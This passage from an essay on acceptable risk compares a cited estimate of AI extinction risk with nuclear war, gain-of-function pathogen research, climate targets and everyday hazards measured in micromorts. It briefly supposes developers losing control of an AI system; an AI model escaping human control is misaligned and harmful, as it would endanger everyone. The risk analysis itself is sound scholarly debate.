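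The racing argument fits the later Cold War better than it fits AI. Once both sides had nuclear weapons, the United States could not remove the Soviet threat by giving up its own arsenal. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so developers could avoid its risks if they all held back. As in the Cold War, if only one country held back, another might go ahead. But leaders who want to survive can decide not to launch missiles, while they might have no comparable choice after losing control of an AI system.

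### Nuclear risk in 2026

The risk of nuclear war continued after the Cold War. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun once every fifteen years, or about 1.1% a year, and the risk during the war to playing every year, or 17%. The war's first three years passed without nuclear use, which would have had a 58% chance even at 17% a year. The Republic of Agora (2025) warned that the New START treaty's expiry, due in February 2026, would leave the United States and Russia with no treaty to reduce their nuclear arsenals.

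Public concern has also grown. In polls cited by Williams and colleagues, the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war was very or fairly likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. The experts in their own survey put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Any risk from AI would add to the nuclear risk, and AI might also make nuclear war more likely, since the more worried participants often mentioned new military technologies.

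## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter germs to learn which changes could make them more dangerous to people. A small part of this work aims to create potential pandemic pathogens. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) defines these as germs that may be highly contagious and highly deadly and are not currently present in the human population. People often call this work gain-of-function research, although that term also covers many harmless experiments. The researchers hope to help the world prepare for pandemics, but a laboratory accident could start one.

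Two public health researchers estimated in 2014 that one laboratory doing research that makes pathogens more dangerous could cause up to 1.4 million expected deaths per year of work. The US government funded some of this research both before and after that estimate. Its funding reveals a high tolerance for the risk of global catastrophe only if officials believed the estimate and judged the research worth the risk. An AI developer might cite the funding to ask for the same allowance, but that argument assumes officials did both.

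### The bird flu experiments

The dispute began with H5N1, a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people but does not spread efficiently between them. About 60% of people with confirmed infections have died. Two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve into a pandemic strain and which warning signs health authorities should look for.

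According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked both teams to hold back their results because it feared that someone could use the details to make a weapon. In early 2012, an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which lasted more than eight months. Both studies appeared in journals that year.

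### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance that a laboratory starts a flu pandemic by the number of people the pandemic would kill. They took their accident rate from US laboratories that handle select agents, a list of germs and toxins under special federal control. Between 2004 and 2010 these laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The calculation has four steps:

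- 4 infections ÷ 2,044 laboratory-years ≈ 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year.
- 0.2% × a 5% to 60% chance that an infection spreads worldwide ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
- 7 billion people × 24% to 38% infected × 1% to 60% of those dying ≈ 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.
- Chance of a pandemic × deaths ≈ 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

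The paper gives the death toll in the third step as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure looks like an error, because the paper's inputs produce about 17 million, and only a toll of roughly that size leads to 2,000 expected deaths. The top of the final range is 700 times the bottom, mostly because the highest fatality rate is 60 times the lowest.

A second set of records gave a higher risk. Laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 full-time years. Lipsitch and Inglesby used this rate to estimate that each year of full-time work by one person would cause, on average, between 10,000 and over 10 million deaths.

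They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra protections, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the accident rate look lower than it was, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States. The calculation also leaves out theft and deliberate misuse. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes those risks as especially difficult, if not impossible, to estimate with confidence.

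### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He used the same US accident records but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory, which ten people had access to. He concluded that an infection there would spread to others far less often than once in 33 billion years.

| Chance | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
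|---|---|---|---|
| Someone catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 1 in a million | 2,000-fold |
| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 2.5 to 30 in a million | 20,000-fold |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion | 40 million-fold |

The largest part of the gap comes from the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on. Fouchier lowered his estimate of this chance by a factor of 100 because vaccinated workers on antiviral drugs should shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed, and by two because the viruses had adapted to ferrets. He also lowered the estimated chance of infection by a factor of 10 to account for sealed cabinets, training and similar precautions, although he acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each one worked. The three round numbers (10, 100 and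 100) together lower the estimated risk 100,000-fold, while his other changes lower it only about 400-fold.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called both the factor of ten and the factor for quarantine arbitrary. They thought vaccination and prompt treatment would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also said Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the accident records had already received vaccines or drugs.

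Fouchier had pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and treated the rate as less than one infection in the whole period. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that zero events are consistent with a rate up to three times as high, and that he should have counted only the years laboratories spent on viruses. They also cited accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan.

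Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging objection is that Fouchier's precautions could all fail together. Quarantine and early treatment don't help if nobody notices the infection. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe, so the precautions inside could not protect the people who received it. If there is a 1% chance of a failure like this, and their lowest estimate then applies, the risk is one in a million per laboratory-year, over 30,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg found the same problem in arguments for the safety of particle colliders.

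Fouchier's claim that the viruses would spread poorly among people also weakens the case for making them. He had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and both teams had presented their work as a guide to human pandemics. If results in ferrets don't predict much about people, both the danger and the benefit are smaller. Fouchier replied that ferrets can still teach researchers how airborne transmission works, which is true, but that is a smaller benefit than advance warning of a pandemic.

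He also observed that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is a version of the argument of dominant risk that Kent criticised in the debate over particle colliders. The comparison also depends on how many laboratories do the work. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate, about 33 laboratories would together cause pandemics as often as nature does.

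### The Gryphon assessment

The US National Institutes of Health paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research Progress Update* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015) described plans to estimate the chance that an infection occurs outside containment, that it escapes local control, and that it becomes a global pandemic.

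NIH wanted to know the absolute risk, but Gryphon could supply only relative risks, which compare one kind of experiment with another. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, blamed missing data. They had concluded that human error was the main source of risk, yet found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, so they borrowed error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and no count of the high-containment laboratories in operation.

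Others have nevertheless drawn absolute figures from Gryphon's work. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from it a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in US research of this kind causes a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four because it assumes that three-quarters of the research happens outside the US. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) works largely from the numbers in Gryphon's draft and puts the chance that a laboratory infection starts a pandemic at 0.4%. That is about a twelfth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest value but more than 100 times Fouchier's highest.

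These figures suggest that Lipsitch and Inglesby may have been too pessimistic about how easily an infection spreads, and that Fouchier was far too optimistic. But the figures only weakly support any particular number, since Gryphon's own researchers did not think they could give one.

### What the US government decided

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes a series of safety lapses that NIH and the CDC reported in 2014. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such experiments to pause them voluntarily.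 NIH had more than 250 active projects on these viruses, and the pause affected 18.

The pause gave officials time to commission the Gryphon study and ask NSABB for advice, and NSABB (2016) used the study in its recommendations. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the board concluded that a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need additional federal oversight. In 2017 the White House recommended that departments review such projects before funding them, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for doing so. This case-by-case review replaced the general pause. Reviewers had to consider a project's risks and benefits and whether the researchers could carry it out safely.

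In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, which agencies had a year to put into practice. On 5 May 2025, as that year ended, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until they had done so. NIH suspended funding for such projects in June. It also ended funding for projects in foreign countries that the government considered hostile or lacking adequate research oversight. In January 2026, GAO reported that the suspension would last until the new policy took effect. By then, members of Congress had also introduced bills to ban some of this research or to give an independent board power over its funding.

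### Asilomar, where the work stopped first

Biologists had faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but other scientists persuaded him to stop because the bacteria might escape. The National Academy of Sciences then asked him to chair a committee on the danger. In 1974 the committee called for a moratorium on certain experiments, and AI Impacts reports that biologists observed it even though they disagreed about whether it was needed.

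The following year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar, in California, with twelve journalists present. They agreed that most experiments could resume under strict guidelines, but not those with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes. NIH made the guidelines a condition of funding and relaxed many of them over the following decades, as the research proved mostly safe.

The biologists did not set a numerical limit, because they had no way to calculate the risk. Berg recalled in 2015 that committee members thought there was probably little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". In 2007 he said that they had overestimated the danger but that caution was sensible when they had no data. His view is reasonable, since a delay of about a year was minor compared with the harm they feared.

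Bird flu researchers, unlike the scientists at Asilomar, paused in 2012 only after they had made the viruses, and the government stopped funding such work more than two years later. AI development is more like the bird flu case, because companies usually release a system and then study what it can do in the world. An open letter in 2023 called for a moratorium on advanced AI systems, but AI Impacts found late that year that none had followed.

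### Tolerance, dispute or neglect

To accept a risk of this size deliberately, officials would have needed some idea of how large it was, which the Gryphon study could not provide. Ritterson and Casagrande say that the study's lack of absolute numbers left questions about the acceptable level of risk unresolved. The 2017 framework described how officials should review a project but set no limit on expected deaths.

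The dispute over the size of the risk also makes officials' tolerance hard to infer, because officials with very different limits could approve the same grant. An official who believed Fouchier could approve his research with a very strict limit, since his highest figure implies only about 0.04 expected deaths a year even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people. An official who believed Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate would have to accept 1.4 million expected deaths a year.

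This dispute lasted partly because of poor oversight. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year, about 0.1% of one NIH institute's budget, could do much to fill the gaps in the accident data. GAO recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but nobody had acted on this by December 2025. GAO also found that HHS did not always tell the public how it had judged and reduced the risks of the research it reviewed. However, officials had carried out all but nine of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen safety from the past decade, and the government twice stopped funding the most worrying experiments.

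The government seems to have funded the research without finding out how dangerous it was, then changed course when accidents or politics made the danger hard to ignore. This is poor evidence that it weighed the risk and accepted it. It is even weaker evidence that people in other countries accepted the risk, which they also faced because a pandemic would cross borders. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that countries typically learn of such work elsewhere only when a journal publishes it.

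### The same expected deaths from AI

Dividing expected yearly deaths by a world population of 8.2 billion gives the yearly extinction risk that would cause the same number of expected deaths. This is how much AI risk these estimates would allow if someone treated them as acceptable. The Gryphon row combines the accident probabilities above with a toll of 4 million to 80 million deaths, which *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports from Gryphon's analysis of laboratory outbreaks of natural flu strains.

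| Estimate | Expected deaths a year | Matching AI extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier's highest figure, if 1.4 billion die | 0.04 | 1 in 200 billion |
| Gryphon's figures, all US research | 80 to 80,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one laboratory, low | 2,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one laboratory, high | 1.4 million | 1 in 6,000 |
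| The same high estimate for 18 laboratories | 25 million | 1 in 330 |
| Hubinger's estimate for AI | 85 million | 1 in 95 |

Hubinger's estimate is about 60 times the high figure for one laboratory and more than 40,000 times the low one. If each of the 18 projects affected by the 2014 pause counts as a laboratory, their combined risk on the high estimate is almost a third of Hubinger's, but these are the projects the government stopped funding. The lowest Gryphon figure happens to match Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

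Equal expected deaths do not make the outcomes equally bad. More than three-quarters of humanity would survive the worst pandemic that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, but extinction would also rule out future generations. Anyone who cares about those generations should therefore set the highest acceptable probability of extinction below the table's figure.

AI's potential benefits are much broader than those of this research, which could justify accepting a higher risk from AI. GAO found general agreement that such experiments had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but no general agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments. CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding strains there with warning signs that the ferret studies had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those strains were more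 dangerous than others.

They also argued that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, not with doing nothing. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) found a similar principle in the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. Under this principle, experiments that endanger life must offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods cannot provide. By this test, a cure that a less dangerous AI system could discover would not count in favour of building a more dangerous one.

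Governments can stop pathogen research more easily than AI development. A few public agencies pay for much of it, and the scientists affected by the 2014 pause could turn to other work on the same diseases. Private companies pay for most advanced AI and earn money from it, so withholding grants would have little effect on them. This may explain why a government would tolerate more risk from AI than from a virus laboratory, but an activity's risk is no more acceptable because the activity is hard to stop. That difficulty is a reason to set the limit before the work begins, as the biologists did in 1974.

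## Climate targets that accept a chance of failure

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above its pre-industrial level and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Climate scientists can't say exactly how much warming a given amount of pollution will cause, so they attach probabilities to these targets. A policy designed to give a 67% chance of staying below 2°C has a one-in-three chance of missing the target even if everyone follows it. Hubinger's estimate for AI, a risk of more than 10%, is the chance that everyone dies, which is a far worse outcome than narrowly missing a climate target, even if the figure sounds modest beside one in three. A world that has warmed by 2.1°C is more dangerous but still has billions of people in it.

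### From a temperature to a probability

Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. According to the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Each temperature limit therefore has a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit without exceeding it. Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculates the budget for 1.5°C in these steps:

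- Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24°C on average over 2016–2025, and pollutants other than carbon dioxide will add about 0.10°C.
- 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C left for carbon dioxide.
- 0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
- 360 − 220 ≈ 140 billion tonnes, after subtracting what people have emitted since then and a small allowance for effects such as thawing permafrost.

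The published budget is 130 billion tonnes, which differs from the result above presumably because the inputs there are rounded. It gives a 50% chance of success because it uses the middle estimate of warming per tonne. A planner who wants better odds has to assume that each tonne causes more warming, which shrinks the budget. The table gives budgets in billions of tonnes.

| Limit | Counted from the start of | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
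|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2020 (IPCC) | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.5°C | 2026 (Forster) | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7°C | 2020 (IPCC) | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 1.7°C | 2026 (Forster) | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 2°C | 2020 (IPCC) | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |
| 2°C | 2026 (Forster) | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

At the 2025 emissions rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the carbon budget would last 25 years for a 50% chance of staying below 2°C, about 20 years for a 67% chance and about 16 years for an 83% chance.

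The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2021), in *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers*, says that choosing the likelihood of staying within a temperature limit is a value judgement, just like choosing the limit. He adds that a carbon budget with a 50% chance of meeting the limit can mean either that warming will exceed the limit in one case out of two, or that governments will have to tighten their policies later in one case out of two to stay within it.

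### What the percentages leave out

The odds mostly reflect uncertainty about how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted will cause. That warming depends on how much of the gas the oceans and land absorb and, above all, on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

The odds only partly account for uncertainty about past warming, which the IPCC put at 550 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in either direction, more than its whole budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. They leave out uncertainty about how the climate responds after emissions reach net zero, which is another 420 billion tonnes either way. When Forster includes the missing uncertainties, the budgets for a high chance of staying within low warming limits become negative, which means that people could meet those limits with that likelihood only by removing carbon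 dioxide from the air.

Different methods also give different budgets. Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026) reports that the Global Carbon Project's latest estimate leaves 150 billion tonnes from the start of 2027 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is more than Forster's figure for a year earlier, although people emitted over 40 billion tonnes in the intervening year.

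These odds also apply only if policy succeeds. Forster's budgets require methane emissions to fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, and no budget includes the chance that governments will exceed it. Portfolio reports that current policies give only a 6% chance of staying below 2°C this century. That is a 94% risk of missing the target, compared with one in three if the world keeps to the 67% budget.

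### Where the targets stand

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an opinion on what states must do about climate change. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the court treated limiting warming to 1.5°C as the main goal of the Paris Agreement, because of the scientific consensus and later decisions by the agreement's members. The court said states must make "adequate contributions" to that goal, but its opinion does not bind governments, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*.

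By October 2026 the goal could no longer be met in its original form. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found in its annual Emissions Gap Report that warming would exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C whatever governments did. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the best path UNEP considered has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall 45% by 2035, but countries' pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%. It also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

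UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Its outlook is worse than in 2025, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). A year earlier, according to Eos, UNEP put the chance of staying below 1.5°C at 21% if countries kept all their promises. The November 2026 climate summit ended without an agreement.

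As the odds of staying below 1.5°C fell sharply, the goal became returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it. The higher chance of failure did not require anyone to stop emitting. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft that exceeds a limit on crashes, but the Paris goals have no equivalent means of enforcement. They are aims with odds attached, which makes them a poor model for a risk limit on AI.

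### How likely extreme warming is

The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman argued in *Climate Shock* (2015) that the most important climate risk is extreme warming. Energy forecasts at the time implied that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2100, two and a half times the pre-industrial level. Wagner and Weitzman's middle estimate of the eventual warming at that concentration was 3.4°C, but they gave an 11% chance of more than 6°C.

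High values are hard to rule out because warming feeds on itself, for instance by melting ice that would have reflected sunlight. In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007), Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker explained the effect with a standard formula, where f is the strength of these feedbacks:

warming from doubled carbon dioxide ≈ 1.2°C ÷ (1 − f)

If f is 0.6, the warming is 3°C. If the true value is 0.4, the warming is 2°C, but if it is 0.8, the warming is 6°C. An error of 0.2 in f can therefore mean 1°C less warming or 3°C more.

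Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan focused on outcomes with a 1-in-20 chance in *Well below 2 °C* (2017). They called warming above 1.5°C dangerous, above 3°C catastrophic, and above 5°C unknown, with possible threats to human existence. They found about a 5% chance of catastrophic warming by 2050 if emissions went unchecked. Ramanathan compared this to boarding a plane with a 1-in-20 chance of crashing.

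Under Xu and Ramanathan's definition, current policies carry a 25% chance of catastrophe, because Portfolio gives a 25% chance of warming above 3°C. This is well above Hubinger's 10%, but the two figures describe very different events. Xu and Ramanathan define "catastrophic" as a range of temperatures, so someone still has to estimate how many people would die at 3°C.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They argued that climate change could contribute to such a catastrophe through famine, war and disease, and that researchers had neglected the worst cases. They did not estimate the probability. Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for nuclear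 war.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to Kemp and colleagues that climate researchers already give too much attention to extreme cases, because many studies use emissions scenarios that are no longer plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that the most catastrophic outcomes remain plausible and neglected. The two positions are partly compatible, since researchers can overuse high-emissions scenarios and still pay too little attention to how societies might collapse at 3°C of warming.

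Estimates of climate sensitivity have also narrowed. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates, and found a 90% range of 2.3°C to 4.7°C. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Some scientists think the best estimate is too low, including James Hansen, whose team estimated 4.8°C in 2023. The IPCC says that warming well above its very likely range "cannot be ruled out".

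The IPCC's narrower range lowers Wagner and Weitzman's risk estimate only slightly. A skewed bell curve (a lognormal distribution) with a middle value of 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C matches the upper half of that range. At 700 parts per million, it gives about a 9% chance of eventually exceeding 6°C, compared with their 11%. The curve has a thinner tail than theirs, but its higher middle value nearly offsets this. A much better reason for optimism is that governments can avoid reaching 700 parts per million.

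### The chance of 4°C under a 2°C policy

Economists and officials long treated 450 parts per million as the concentration that would hold warming to about 2°C. Each doubling of the greenhouse gas concentration adds the same amount of warming, and going from 280 to 450 parts per million is log₂(450 ÷ 280), or about 0.68 of a doubling. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C per doubling, the eventual warming is 0.68 × 3, or about 2.05°C.

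The same policy would produce 4°C or more of warming only if climate sensitivity were at least 4 ÷ 0.684, or about 5.8°C. On the curve matched to the IPCC's range, the chance of this is about 1.6%, or 1 in 63. The table compares that curve with one matched to Wagner and Weitzman's published figures.

| Eventual warming above | IPCC's range | Wagner and Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 53% | 40% |
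| 3°C | 11% | 12% |
| 4°C | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 6°C | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The two curves nearly agree at 3°C but differ tenfold at 6°C. Scientists have much less evidence about the far tail, so the result there depends mostly on which curve someone chooses.

Carbon budgets lead to a much lower chance of 4°C of warming. Warming had reached 1.37°C by 2025. For it to reach 4°C within Forster's 67% budget of 860 billion tonnes, each 1,000 billion tonnes would have to add about 3°C, nearly seven times the best estimate. Under the probability distribution used to calculate the budgets, the chance of this is practically zero.

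The answers differ because they assume different policies. The first calculation holds concentrations at 450 parts per million for centuries while the oceans continue to warm. A carbon budget assumes that net emissions stop, after which natural absorption lowers the concentration and roughly cancels the delayed warming. Even then, the "practically zero" risk depends on a model that may be wrong, as with the collider calculations. If there is a 1% chance that the budget method is badly wrong, and a 10% chance of 4°C of warming in that case, the risk of that warming is 1 in 1,000.

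### Whether the climate precedent supports accepting AI risk

Climate targets have an advantage over nuclear deterrence as a precedent, because governments negotiated them openly. Some public bodies have also adopted explicit odds of meeting a target. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court based part of a ruling on a national carbon budget calculated for a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. A supporter of AI development could conclude that societies can accept a stated chance of failure through a serious public process, and that governments should negotiate an acceptable chance of failure for AI.

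This is a good argument for negotiating, but it does not justify a 10% risk of extinction. The Paris Agreement does not attach probabilities to its temperature goals. Scientists and officials added them afterwards, partly by convention. The IPCC calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66%, so 67% is a natural choice for a table. An official who picks the 67% column is deciding how fast to cut emissions when the physics is uncertain, which does not imply that a one-in-three chance of ruin is acceptable.

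By 2015 the world had already warmed considerably and depended on fossil fuels, so every policy available to governments left some chance of exceeding 2°C. An AI company, by contrast, can avoid the risk from a more dangerous system by not building it.

Another difference is that a climate policy can fail by a small amount. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian, and governments can watch the temperature and tighten their policies. But some of the damage is permanent on any human timescale. The IPCC expects seas to rise by 2 to 6 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 2°C, and it cannot rule out abrupt changes such as much faster melting in Antarctica. AI developers can also make corrections between releases, but only if warning signs appear before they lose control. If the first clear sign is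 the loss of control itself, Rogelj's second reading, in which a bad result leads to stricter policy later, no longer applies.

Open negotiation did not produce consent from everyone at risk, either. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for a large group of developing countries, said that 2°C of warming meant certain death for Africa. Small island states campaigned for 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement includes that figure largely because of them. The court noted in its opinion that even 1.5°C is not considered safe for most nations, IISD reported. After UNEP concluded that the world would overshoot 1.5°C, Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, spoke of the emotion of people who had "fought so hard" for the limit, as quoted in Changemakr Asia's *A landmark UN report says the world will overshoot the 1.5°C climate* (2026). The countries with the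 most to lose took part in the negotiations, but they could not make the largest emitters keep to what was agreed.

A British example is a more useful model for AI policy. In 2008 the Committee on Climate Change, which advises the UK government, recommended aiming for a central estimate of about 2°C of warming by 2100 while keeping the chance of 4°C to around 1% or less. It accepted roughly even odds of missing the target but set a far stricter limit for a much worse outcome. An AI regulator could similarly tolerate frequent failures to meet a goal for fraud or job losses and set a separate limit for extinction. That limit should be well below 1%, since 4°C of warming would leave most people alive. Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times even the British limit.

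## Driving, smoking and other everyday hazards

Governments negotiated their climate targets, but most everyday risks, such as those of driving, smoking and swimming, are never negotiated. These risks can be measured in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a unit the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed around 1980. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 40,901 road deaths in 2023, in a population of about 335 million. That is about 122 deaths per million people, so the average risk that year was about 122 micromorts.

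A 1% chance that AI kills everyone is 10,000 micromorts for each person, equal to the risk from 82 years on American roads. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, is over 10,500 micromorts a year, or 86 times the road risk. For AI to be no more dangerous to each person than American roads, the chance that it kills everyone within ten years would have to be below about 1 in 820.

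### Everyday risks in micromorts

The table gives average yearly risks for Americans. The 1979 figures use death counts from the Cato Institute, which took them from federal and National Safety Council records. Most of the recent figures use approximate counts from the CDC.

| Cause of death | 1979 | Early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Road crashes | 243 | 122 |
| Falls | 60 | 140 |
| Accidental poisoning, including drug overdoses | 21 | 300 |
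| Drowning | 31 | 13 |
| Lightning | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Smoking is far more dangerous than driving. The CDC estimates that it causes more than 480,000 American deaths a year, or about 1,400 micromorts per American, but smokers bear most of that risk. Roughly 440,000 of those deaths come from people's own smoking. If they all occurred among the country's 29 million current smokers, each smoker would face about 15,000 micromorts a year. The true figure is lower because many of those who die had already quit.

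A smoker's yearly risk may therefore be close to Hubinger's estimate for AI. But smoking mostly kills people late in life, and a death at 85 counts the same in micromorts as a death at 5. People would lose many more years of life on average from an equal risk of extinction.

Other risks are easier to state per jump or per mile. The United States Parachute Association recorded ten deaths in about 3.65 million jumps in 2023, or 2.7 micromorts per jump. The United States had one road death for every 79 million miles driven, so a 79-mile trip creates about one micromort, shared between the people in the car and everyone they might hit.

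### The comparison as a warning and as a permission

In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project published a report on catastrophic risks, including AI. According to The Atlantic, the report claimed that the average American was more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash. The claim relied on an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 1,000 micromorts, from the British government's Stern Review of climate economics. The review had assumed that figure, rather than estimating it from evidence, to decide how much weight to give future benefits.

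Bill Gates used cars to make the opposite case in his 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He pointed out that after the first crash, people introduced speed limits, licences and safety standards instead of banning cars. Gates was writing about risks that AI already posed or soon would, and he set aside AI that could learn any task. His comparison is reasonable for fraud or faulty software, where people can learn from the first cases, but not for extinction.

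Kent considers a more direct argument for allowing risky physics experiments. Few people try to live as long as possible, and many enjoy risky pleasures, so perhaps humanity as a whole should not worry much about very small risks either. He grants that this is arguable, but replies that most people strongly share the aim of preserving lives, while they don't agree on any other basis for policy. Mountaineers also risk mainly their own lives, whereas the experiments might risk everyone's.

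### What behaviour reveals

The best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour is Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk*, from 1969. Starr, an engineer, thought that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost by trial, error and correction. He compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits, assuming that the preferences in past accident records would last long enough to guide future decisions. He reached three tentative conclusions:

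- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- They seem to use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks.
- The risk they accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit.

If acceptable risk from AI rose with the cube of the benefit, as Starr concluded for other technologies, a system with ten times the benefits of an existing technology could carry 1,000 times the risk. But Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so ten times the benefit would allow only about 63 times the risk.

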